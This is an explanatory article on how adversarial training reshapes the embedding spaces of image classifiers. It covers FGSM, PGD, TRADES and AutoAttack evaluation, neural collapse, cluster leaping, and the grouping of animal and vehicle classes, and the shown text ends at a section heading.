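# How Adversarial Training Changes the Embedding Spaces of Neural Networks

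## What are embeddings, adversarial examples and adversarial training?

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters each input in the way that most increases the network's error, and the network learns to classify the altered input correctly. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, after they found that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate network confidently misclassify an image. Before a network assigns a class, it turns each image into an internal vector, called an embedding. Adversarial training changes how these vectors are arranged, as well as the network's final answers.

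Most of the experiments use one of four image collections, MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, divided into 10 and 100 classes respectively. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, usually divided into 1,000 classes.

### Embeddings, class means and clusters

A deep classifier has two parts. The first contains every layer except the last and turns an input x into a vector R(x). The second is a single linear layer, which computes one score for each class c:

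s_c(x) = w_c · R(x) + b_c

Here the weight vector w_c and the constant b_c are learned in training, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) takes R(x) from the penultimate layer, the last one before the scores, and calls it the representation of x. This vector is also called an embedding, and it is usually much shorter than the input. For example, a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized network, reduces a CIFAR-10 image from 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each) to 512.

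Because the last layer is linear, the boundaries between classes are flat in embedding space, even if they are contorted in image space. Altering an image doesn't change the last layer's weights, so an attack can change the predicted class only by moving the image's embedding across one of these boundaries.

Distance between two embeddings usually means Euclidean distance, ‖R(x₁) − R(x₂)‖₂. Its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the last layer's weights by ten would make every distance ten times larger without changing any predictions. Comparing raw distances across networks therefore means little, and such comparisons need angles or ratios instead.

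For n inputs x₁ to xₙ of class c, the class mean is the average of their embeddings, μ_c = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ). *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also subtracts the global mean, the average over all classes, before measuring the angles between class means. A class's cluster is the cloud of its embeddings around the class mean. This cloud has no exact boundary, so deciding whether an embedding falls inside it requires a stated criterion, such as how far the class's own embeddings usually lie from their mean. A simple classification rule assigns each embedding to the class whose mean is nearest. Late in standard training, this rule comes to agree with the network's own predictions, as part of a pattern called neural collapse in which clusters shrink towards their means.

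### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) formally defines adversarial examples only for an input x that the network correctly classifies as c. An input z is an adversarial example for x if the network gives its highest score for z to a class other than c, z lies within a distance ε of x, and z is a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1.

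The number ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on the distance measure. Most papers use one of two measures. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may shift all of an image's 3,072 values at once, each by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is shared across the values, so the attacker could shift one value by half its range or all of them by a little over two brightness steps each.

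Both figures are usual for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of defended networks, adopted them along with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. Such limits are meant to keep the true label unchanged. For example, a picture of a frog still plainly shows a frog after its pixel values shift by up to 8/255. Papers variously write practically the same budget as 8/255, "0.031" or "8" (on a scale of 0 to 255).

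### Why small changes add up

A change of three per cent per value can matter even to a classifier that copes well with blur and noise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation that requires only a linear model with many inputs.

Suppose a model scores a CIFAR image x as w · x, a weighted sum of the image's 3,072 values, and every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker can change each value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314 (a limit in the ℓ∞ norm). To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative, ignoring here that values close to black or white cannot move the full distance. Each change raises the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, or about 0.00031, but all 3,072 changes together raise it by about 0.96.

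If each value instead changes by the same amount but with a random sign, the contributions mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is √3072 × 0.00031, or about 0.017. The aligned perturbation has √3072 (about 55) times the effect, even though both perturbations are the same size in either norm. This is why a network can work under heavy random noise but fail under a faint, well-chosen pattern.

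In general, Goodfellow and colleagues note, if the n weights have average size m, the worst perturbation shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of inputs while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. The worst shift in the same model is smaller under an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, at 0.5 × ‖w‖₂, or about 0.28.

Real networks are not linear, so it is unclear how far the argument applies to them. Many are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. If the linear account held as stated, an image and its adversarial counterpart should lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this and found them in different regions, with more non-linearity along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above still shows why high dimension helps an attacker, but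 it does not fully explain why deep networks fail.

### Finding adversarial examples: FGSM and PGD

For a linear model the worst direction is the sign of the weights. For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The loss L is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class y. With θ for the network's weights, their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a single step:

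x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Computing each perturbation takes only one backward pass through the network. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, these perturbations made a maxout network misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

A single long step relies on the gradient at x remaining a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

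xₖ₊₁ = Π[ xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₖ, y)) ]

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection Π moves the point to the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, it clips any value that differs from the original by more than ε back to that limit. The starting point x₀ is either the original image or a random point within the budget. Despite its name, the procedure increases the loss, because it performs descent on the negative of the loss. Su and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255, a typical setting for CIFAR-10. They also use a targeted variant, which reduces the loss for a chosen wrong class to steer the prediction to that class.

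PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst point in the budget, because the loss surface has many local maxima. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues tested how much this matters by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it reached were far apart but had similar loss values, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. Later attacks found weaknesses that PGD had missed, though the difference was a few percentage points on networks trained with Mądry and colleagues' method.

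### The training objective and one training step

Standard training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training inputs small. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, looks for weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over inputs x with labels y, and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs the attack finds. If the whole expression were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget could fool the network on typical inputs, but in practice it stays well above zero.

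Each step of their CIFAR-10 training starts with a small batch of labelled images. With the weights frozen, the algorithm moves each image to a random point within the budget of 8/255 and then runs seven PGD steps of 2/255. It computes the network's loss on only the perturbed images, using the original labels. Then it holds the images fixed, computes the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. It discards the perturbed images and computes new perturbations the next time it draws the same image, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones.

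The worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do, so it is not obvious that this recipe lowers the worst-case loss. For smooth functions, a classical result in optimisation called Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient taken at the exact inner maximum gives a direction that reduces the worst-case objective. Adversarial training of neural networks does not meet the theorem's conditions, because the loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues rely on experiment instead, and the adversarial loss they measured fell steadily during training.

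Adversarial training takes more computation than standard training. Seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes to the one that standard training needs. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) put the usual slowdown at more than tenfold.

Earlier work had tried methods that need less computation than PGD training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean images and FGSM images, which cut their MNIST network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained on images with ±ε added to each pixel at random, and the error was still 86.2%, roughly as one would expect from the 55-to-1 ratio in the linear example. Mądry and colleagues found that at larger budgets, a network trained on FGSM examples fits the narrow family of perturbations that a single step can produce and has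 no resistance to PGD. Small networks also had trouble with PGD training, and some ended up predicting the same class for every image.

Adversarial training trains a single network against a search procedure that does not itself learn. It differs from the similarly named training of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks learn by competing with each other.

### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed the best-known variant, TRADES. They begin with an identity. An input counts towards a classifier's robust error if some perturbation within the budget leads to a wrong answer, and that can happen in two ways: the classifier is wrong on the unaltered input already, or it is right but the input lies within ε of a decision boundary. Robust error is thus the sum of natural error and what they call boundary error. The TRADES loss has one term for each:

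L_CE(f(x), y) + β · KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

Here f(x) is the vector of class probabilities for the clean input x, and x′ is its perturbed version. The first term is cross-entropy on the clean input. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities for x′ differ from those for x. The constant β sets the balance between them, and 6 is a common choice. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for it.)

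The label y appears only in the first term of the TRADES loss. Mądry's objective penalises the network for being wrong on the perturbed image, whereas the second term of TRADES penalises it for *changing its output*, right or wrong. PGD therefore searches for the x′ whose probabilities differ most from those of x. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at x, so the algorithm first adds a little random noise to give PGD a direction in which to start. Because clean images enter the loss directly, a practitioner can use β to decide how much natural accuracy to give up for stability. With Mądry's objective, a practitioner can adjust this balance only through the choice of ε.

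### Robust accuracy needs a named attack

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share it classifies correctly under *every* perturbation within the budget. Nobody can compute this for a network of realistic size; as Croce and colleagues note, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead report the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under a particular attack. This is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack may succeed on an image where that one failed.

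The gap can be very large. Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with TRADES and ran several attacks on it. Croce and Hein later tested the same network with AutoAttack, a stronger method. The network's natural accuracy is 84.92%, and all the attacks used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031.

| Attack | Robust accuracy | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| C&W (a margin-based attack) | 81.24% | Zhang and colleagues |
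| DeepFool (steps to the nearest boundary) | 61.38% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | Zhang and colleagues |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 56.43% | Zhang and colleagues |
| AutoAttack | 53.08% | Croce and Hein |

The top row alone would give the misleading impression that the defence had stopped nearly every attack. Using fifty times as many PGD steps, however, made almost no difference, so a large step count is poor evidence of a strong attack.

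The cross-entropy loss is part of the problem. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD can't use it to decide how to change the input. This can happen just because the network's scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant doesn't change the network's decisions, but it can make the attack fail and the network look robust.

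AutoAttack combines four attacks and has no settings for the user to tune. It counts an image as robust only if all four fail on it, so the result doesn't depend on any single attack working. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that divides the gap between the scores of the correct class and a wrong one by another difference between scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and uses no gradients.

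Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published deterministic defences. In all but one case, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and in 13 cases it was lower by more than ten percentage points. For one CIFAR-10 defence, whose paper had claimed 31.4%, PGD with the cross-entropy loss left accuracy at 89.48%, while PGD with the rescaled loss reduced it to zero. Mądry's network did far better, at 44.04% against a reported 47.04%.

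AutoAttack is still the usual standard. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 defended networks from the RobustBench catalogue, all scored with AutoAttack. The most robust CIFAR-10 entry at ℓ∞ 8/255 has a natural accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. These robust accuracies are still upper bounds, and RobustBench excludes some kinds of network, such as those with random components, because no standard attack measures their robustness reliably.

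The budget matters as much as the attack. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that claimed 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.7 after testing only against FGSM. At any budget above 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

### Two ways of being "off"

Most points in the space of 3,072-value images look like television static. Natural photographs fill a tiny part of the space, and neighbouring photographs differ in comparatively few ways, such as the object's orientation, the lighting or the background. The data manifold is the low-dimensional surface near which natural inputs are assumed to lie. Researchers have no equation for it, so they estimate it from samples, often with a generative model, and whether an input counts as off the manifold depends on the estimate. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested early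 on that adversarial examples expose networks' failures at points with low probability under the data distribution. This is close to saying that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, though later evidence is divided.

An input can lie off the data manifold without its embedding lying far from every cluster, and the reverse is also possible. The manifold is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any network, whereas clusters belong to one trained network and move when someone retrains it. When Su and colleagues attacked standard networks with a chosen target class, the perturbed images' embeddings ended up almost exactly at the target's class mean. Such an image may well contain a pattern that no camera would record, and so lie off the manifold, even though its embedding is in the middle of the wrong class's cluster. Conversely, an untouched photograph of an object that the network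 never met in training is a natural image, but its embedding may lie far from every class mean. An atypical adversarial example is one whose embedding lies far from every cluster, so identifying one is not enough to determine where the image lies relative to the manifold.

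## How does adversarial training change the clusters that classes form?

If standard training goes on long enough, the clusters form a very regular pattern, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named neural collapse. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, they trained three types of network on seven image collections and kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. In this late stage, which they call the terminal phase, the loss keeps falling and the embeddings of the training images settle into the pattern. Su and colleagues later examined how attacks affect this pattern and whether it also forms under adversarial training.

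### The four parts of neural collapse

Let h be the embedding of a training image of class c, μ_c the mean of that class, μ_G the global mean and C the number of classes, each with the same number of images. Neural collapse has four parts, which researchers label NC1 to NC4:

- NC1, variability collapse: every embedding approaches its class mean, h → μ_c.
- NC2, equal spacing: the centred class means μ_c − μ_G approach a common length, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
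- NC3, self-duality: the last layer's weight vector for each class turns to point along that class's centred mean, w_c/‖w_c‖ → (μ_c − μ_G)/‖μ_c − μ_G‖.
- NC4, nearest-mean classification: the network's choice comes to match the nearest class mean, arg max_c (w_c · h + b_c) → arg min_c ‖h − μ_c‖.

The cosine in NC2 follows from the fact that centred class means add up to zero. If all C means have length r and every pair has the same cosine t, the squared length of their sum is Cr² + C(C − 1)r²t, and setting this to zero gives t = −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the cosine is −1/9 and the angle is about 96.4 degrees. No arrangement of ten equal-length vectors can put every pair further apart than that, because the squared length of their sum would then be negative. With 100 classes the angle is only 90.6 degrees.

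Mathematicians call this arrangement a simplex. For three classes it is an equilateral triangle and for four a regular tetrahedron. It needs at least C − 1 dimensions, and a ResNet-18 has enough with 512. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) covers networks with too few dimensions for a simplex, where the embeddings still collapse but form other shapes.

Papyan and colleagues prove that NC1 and NC2 imply the other two parts if the last layer is the best linear classifier for the embeddings it receives. They also point out that in a fully collapsed network every class occupies a region of the same shape, so all pairs of classes should be equally easy to confuse.

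They argued that this geometry helps against attacks. For each network, they used DeepFool on 100 test images to estimate the smallest change that would alter the prediction, as a fraction of the image's norm. During the terminal phase, this fraction grew by a median of 0.0252 and a mean of 0.2452, so a few combinations of network and data set must account for most of the average gain. But the required change can grow and still fall within the usual attack budget. When Su and colleagues attacked collapsed networks with PGD at that budget, the networks misclassified every image.

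### Cluster leaping in standard networks

Su and colleagues trained two convolutional networks, a VGG11 and a ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They trained for 400 epochs (passes through the training set), enough to reach the terminal phase, and ran each experiment three times. They later repeated the experiments on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Their main measurements use training images. They attacked these images at regular points during training, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, and computed each attack against the network's current weights.

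The control was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 per value. On a CIFAR image, this noise has a Euclidean length of about 1.74 (√3072 × 8/255), the maximum for any perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget. The noise is therefore at least as large as the attack and differs from it only in that its direction is random.

In the standard networks, noise barely changed any of the four parts of the collapse. PGD reduced accuracy to zero and destroyed the pattern. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, they found neither tight clusters nor equal angles between the class means.

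Grouping the same images by the label that the network now gave them partly restored the pattern. For example, the average embedding of the images classified as dogs pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of the real dogs. The yardstick for closeness was 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, compared with 96 degrees between classes. In this effect, called cluster leaping, the attack moves an embedding out of its own cluster and close to another class mean. An untargeted attack doesn't have to do this, because it only aims to raise the loss on the true class, and moving the embedding just across a boundary or into some empty region would be enough.

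Untargeted attacks also send many images to some wrong classes and few to others, which distorts measurements designed for classes of equal size. Su and colleagues therefore used targeted attacks to make the network classify images from class 1 as class 2, class 2 as class 3, and so on back to class 1. Every attack succeeded. The means of the attacked classes were separated by equal angles, as in a simplex, and pointed in nearly the same directions as the clean means of their target classes. However, their lengths were unequal, and the individual embeddings did not tighten around them.

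So the close match between attacked and clean clusters is in the direction of their average embeddings. Individual attacked embeddings scatter more than clean ones, and some adversarial examples could still end up far from every cluster.

### The same simplex, clean and perturbed

Su and colleagues then trained the same architectures adversarially until the networks classified every training image correctly, both with and without perturbation. Neural collapse occurred in these networks too. The clean and perturbed embeddings each formed a simplex, and the angle between corresponding class means shrank almost to zero, so the two simplices were effectively the same. The perturbed embeddings were more spread out around the class means than the clean or noisy ones. Networks trained at smaller perturbation budgets (2/255, 4/255 and 6/255) gave results between those of standard training and training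 at 8/255.

The angle between clean and perturbed means rose at first and then fell. According to Su and colleagues, the network barely separates the classes early in training, so an attack has no clear cluster to move an embedding out of. As clean clusters form, attacks begin to succeed and the two sets of means move apart, and further training brings them back together.

Standard and adversarially trained networks arrange their class means in the same way, so the arrangement cannot be the source of the robustness. In a ten-class simplex whose means lie at distance r from the centre, any two means are 1.49r apart and the boundary between them is halfway, at 0.745r. Adversarial training changes how far a perturbation of 8/255 can move an embedding. Such a perturbation can move a standard network's embedding past the boundary to another mean, but after adversarial training it cannot move an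 embedding out of its own region, at least on training images.

Collapse is not necessary for robustness, since TRADES networks are robust without it. Su and colleagues trained TRADES networks with β = 6 until both terms of the loss were close to zero. The spread within classes, on clean and perturbed images, remained about ten times as large as under Mądry's method, and the class means did not approach a simplex. Collapse is also not sufficient for robustness, because standard networks collapse but are not robust.

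The TRADES result is odd because the method includes ordinary cross-entropy on clean images, and driving that loss towards zero normally produces collapse. Su and colleagues offer no explanation. Designers of defences have drawn opposite lessons from the geometry. *3D-ANC* (2025) pushes class centres towards equal angles from one another to make a classifier of 3D point clouds more robust, while *CCAR* (2026) replaces the simplex with a structure that gives different classes separate blocks of dimensions.

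### Where in the network the damage happens

All of this concerns the penultimate layer. Su and colleagues also computed class means from the embeddings of clean training images after each earlier block of layers, then assigned each attacked image to the class with the nearest mean.

In the early layers of standard networks, this simple rule classified about 40% of attacked images correctly, on both training and test images. The complete network, which the attack was designed to fool, classified almost none correctly. The collapse measurements are consistent with this, since attacked embeddings were about as clustered as clean ones in the early layers and differed only in later layers. On clean images, the clusters tighten from layer to layer, more slowly in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

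The 40% was measured on PGD perturbations that targeted the network's final output, not the nearest-mean rule, so it is not a robust accuracy. An attack on the early layers would very probably lower it. The result does show that the perturbation does most of its harm in the later layers, and that the early embeddings of an adversarial example still contain much information about its true class. The early layers of adversarially trained networks scored lower on the same test, but Su and colleagues warn that the two numbers are not directly comparable. The attacks also differed, since each network was tested on perturbations made against itself.

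### Collapse belongs to the training images

The description of two simplices merging into one applies to images that the network has already fitted. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, checked whether NC1 also holds for new images in standard training. They measured the ratio of the average squared distance of embeddings from their class mean to the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean. This ratio usually fell to nearly zero on training images, but it stayed well above that on test images in every combination of network and data set they tried.

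They distinguish a strong form of test collapse, in which each new image lands on the mean of its correct class, from a weak form, in which it lands on some class mean, right or wrong. The strong form is close to impossible because it would have to hold for training sets of any size, so you could read the best possible label for any new image from a network trained on only ten images. The weak form is possible in principle, but it did not occur either.

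Collapse on training images does not reliably indicate tighter clusters on test images. Hui and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. Training on more images made the test clusters tighter and the training clusters looser. They stopped training at a fixed loss, and expect that the training clusters would all collapse if training continued indefinitely. A review, *Neural Collapse* (2022), also concludes that any collapse on test data depends entirely on the data.

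Adversarial training widens the gap. Su and colleagues found that test embeddings were even further from collapse under adversarial training than under standard training. Their robust networks classified fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the perturbed test embeddings did not form a simplex. The perfect accuracy on perturbed training images therefore comes largely from memorisation. Adversarial training can keep a training image's embedding in its cluster, but it does so much less reliably for images the network has not seen.

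### Animals and non-animals

Bai, Yan and colleagues (2021) studied adversarially trained networks with a different method in *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* and found that the classes were not equally spaced. They wanted to compare the directions in image space that raise each class's score. A linear classifier has one such direction per class, its weight vector, but a deep network has no fixed direction because the gradient changes from image to image.

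Their solution was to strip a trained network down to its linear parts. They kept the learned weights, deleted the activation functions and batch normalisation, and replaced maximum pooling with average pooling. What remains is a linear function of the image (plus a constant), with one 3,072-value weight vector W_c for each CIFAR-10 class. Multiplying out all the convolutional layers would be impractical, so they fed in an arbitrary image and computed the gradient of each class score with respect to the input. For a linear function this gradient is W_c, whichever image they use. They then computed the cosine for every pair of classes:

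corr(i, j) = (W_i · W_j) / (‖W_i‖₂ ‖W_j‖₂)

In an adversarially trained VGG-16, the ten classes of CIFAR-10 formed two blocks, one of the six animals (bird, cat, deer, dog, frog and horse) and one of the four vehicles (aeroplane, car, ship and truck), which Bai and colleagues call non-animals. Correlations between classes were close to +1 within a block and close to −1 across blocks. Standard networks did not show the blocks clearly. ResNet-18 networks adversarially trained for 200 epochs with a perturbation limit of 8/255 gave a similar result on three other image datasets.

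Correlations this extreme mean that the ten weight vectors lie almost along a single line, with the animals pointing one way and the vehicles the other. The stripped network can therefore do little more than measure how animal-like an image is. The full network's ability to distinguish cats from dogs must depend mostly on the parts that Bai and colleagues removed, so the matrix describes one coarse component of what the network computes. Their argument that it reflects the full network rests only on intuition. As a check, they trained a network that was linear from the start, so nothing had to be removed. The adversarially trained version again showed the grouping, though it was a poor classifier, with 29.21% natural accuracy against 39.53% for the standard version.

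Their measurement on complete networks is more telling. They averaged the embeddings of each class to get a centre Z_a, and divided each distance between centres by the largest distance from the same class:

F(a, b) = ‖Z_a − Z_b‖₂ / max_c ‖Z_a − Z_c‖₂

F is a ratio, so it can be compared fairly between networks. Classes from the same superclass (a broader category such as "animal") also lay closer together in adversarially trained networks than in standard ones.

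Attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 followed the same division. Untargeted PGD often changed the predicted class from one animal to another, but almost never from a vehicle to an animal. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports a similar pattern under adversarial training. Cats lie closer to dogs, birds and deer than to cars and trucks, and the network confuses similar classes more often. Bai and colleagues also added a penalty that strengthens the grouping, and accuracy under AutoAttack rose slightly, from 46.58% to 47.21% at the best checkpoint.

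### Does the grouping carry over to new subclasses?

If adversarially trained networks represent superclasses better, they should also handle subpopulation shift better, where the test data contain unfamiliar members of a superclass. Bai and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 superclasses of five. In their default test, they trained networks on four classes from each of four superclasses (fish, flowers, household electrical devices and people) and tested them on the fifth. They counted a prediction as correct if it named the right superclass. The perturbation budget in training was only 2/255.

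| Network | Training | Superclass accuracy, familiar classes | Superclass accuracy, new classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Standard | 85.50% | 71.75% |
| AlexNet | Adversarial | 84.75% | 72.75% |
| ResNet-18 | Standard | 90.93% | 80.75% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 87.94% | 82.50% |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 92.31% | 77.25% |
| DenseNet-121 | Adversarial | 90.18% | 81.00% |

In all three cases the adversarially trained network was worse on familiar classes and better on new ones. The gains on new classes are small. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so four new classes give 400 images, and the ResNet-18's advantage of 1.75 percentage points amounts to seven images. With other choices of superclass the advantage ranged from 0.2 to 5.4 points. When all four superclasses were kinds of animal, the adversarially trained network did worse, at 28.00% against 30.25%. It also did worse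 when Bai and colleagues raised the training budget to 3/255 on another selection of classes, which suggests that stronger adversarial training does not always produce a better hierarchy. Adversarial training probably helps a little when the superclasses are very different, but the evidence for a more general benefit is weak.

Bai and colleagues describe the grouping as semantic, meaning that it reflects what the classes are and not just how their images look. But animals and vehicles also differ in outline, texture and background, so a network could separate them in CIFAR-10 without anything like a human concept of an animal.

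A recent experiment gives further reason for caution. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) took four of the most robust ImageNet classifiers and used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two of them confidently disagreed. The pictures covered every combination of eight classes, four animals and four vehicles, so for many pictures one classifier favoured an animal and the other a vehicle. Sixty people chose between the same two labels.

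Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time (48.6% to 51.3%) on the pictures made with it. When two classifiers disagree and a person must side with one of them, their average agreement with people has to be 50%, so these figures show only that people did not consistently side with any one of the four. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult and are not small perturbations of photographs, so these results do not contradict the low success rate of attacks between superclasses. They do suggest that a robust network's boundary between animals and vehicles is often in a different place from ours.

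Training against attacks on individual classes also does not always protect the broader categories, or superclasses, that contain them. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) found that several adversarially trained models that match images to text labels remained vulnerable to attacks aimed at superclasses.

### Can classes be equally spaced and grouped?

The two findings seem to conflict, but the studies measured different things, and perhaps at different stages of training. In a simplex, a cat is as far from a dog as from a truck, whereas Bai and colleagues report that the cat is closer to the dog.

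| | Su and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they measured | Angles between class means, their lengths, and spread within classes | Correlations in a linearised network; relative distances between class centres |
| Images used | Training images, with a separate check on test images | None needed for the correlations; not specified for the class centres |
| Length of adversarial training | 400 epochs, learning rate cut after 100 and 150 | 200 epochs, learning rate cut after 75 and 90 |
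| Fit to perturbed training images | 100% | Not stated |

The correlations of the linearised network can be consistent with a simplex. Let A be the stripped network's linear map from the image to the embedding, so that W_c = Aᵀw_c, where w_c is the last layer's weight vector for class c. Suppose that the w_c form a perfect simplex, but that images change A's output far more along one direction u of the embedding space than along any other. Then W_c is approximately (w_c · u)Aᵀu, a multiple of the same vector for every class. The correlation between classes i and j is therefore close to +1 if w_i · u and w_j · u have the same sign, and close to −1 if they have opposite signs. Equal angles in the last layer can thus coexist with two sharp blocks in the input space. Whether real networks work this way is untested.

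The attack results are compatible with a simplex for a similar reason. Neural collapse fixes where the clusters are, but it doesn't limit how far a perturbation can move a particular image. A photograph of a cat may need a smaller change to reach the dog cluster than the truck cluster, even if both clusters are the same distance away. Papyan and colleagues' remark that no two classes should be easier to confuse than any other two holds for the geometry of the last layer, but an attack works through all the layers before it.

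The distances between class centres are harder to reconcile. In an exact simplex, F(a, b) equals 1 for every pair of different classes, so if some classes visibly group together, the collapse was incomplete in the networks or on the images that Bai and colleagues used.

A small departure from equal angles could easily show as two blocks on a colour map of relative distances. Suppose that the ten centred means have equal length, that every animal–vehicle pair has a cosine of −0.2, and that cosines within each group are equal. Since the means add up to zero, the cosine must be −0.04 between animals and about 0.07 between vehicles. Su and colleagues track equal angles by the average deviation of the cosines from −1/9, which here is only about 0.09. But two animals are 7% closer together than an animal and a vehicle, and two vehicles are 12% closer.

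Work on standard training suggests why a hierarchy might appear early and fade later. *Hypernym Bias* (Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin, 2025) followed several networks as they learned ImageNet, whose classes belong to a hierarchy of word meanings. The networks came close to their final accuracy on broad categories within the first epochs, and learned the specific classes later. They did not learn randomly assembled categories of the same sizes as early, so having fewer labels to choose from does not alone explain the result. Towards the end of training, neural collapse removed the relations between classes from the penultimate layer.

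In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. At one stage the embeddings formed ten clusters based on the content of the images, and these later merged into five, matching the new labels. Each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones, even after 1,000 epochs of training. Yang and colleagues recovered the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on test images by clustering the embeddings without labels and training a linear classifier on the result. Collapse can thus look complete by standard measures while finer structure remains within the clusters.

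This could explain the conflict. Adversarial training fits its training data more slowly than standard training because every image gets a new perturbation each time it is used. After 200 epochs, Bai and colleagues' standard networks may have been well into the terminal phase while their adversarially trained networks had not yet reached it. If so, part of the difference they attribute to robustness would come from how far each network had progressed in training. However, their adversarially trained ResNet-18 can't have been at an early stage, because it was already overfitting by the end, with accuracy under AutoAttack falling from 46.58% at the best checkpoint to 41.90% at the last. The explanation also assumes that the same sequence occurs under adversarial training, but Malashin and colleagues and Yang and colleagues studied only standard training.

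If the class centres instead came from test images, the conflict largely disappears, because test embeddings don't collapse and can shift towards similar classes. The optimiser is a less likely explanation because both groups used stochastic gradient descent, although *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* (2026) does link collapse to the training algorithm.

A simple experiment would settle the matter. It would train one network adversarially for 400 epochs and record the angles between class means and the relative distances F throughout, separately for training and test images, with a standard network at the same training accuracy for comparison. If the blocks fade on the training images as the simplex forms, the grouping is a stage that adversarial training prolongs. If the blocks persist after the angles have become equal to within about a percent, unequal lengths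 of the class means would have to explain them. A TRADES network would also be worth including, since its class means never reach a simplex and nobody has reported whether they group by superclass instead.

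## Does making clusters tighter make a network robust?

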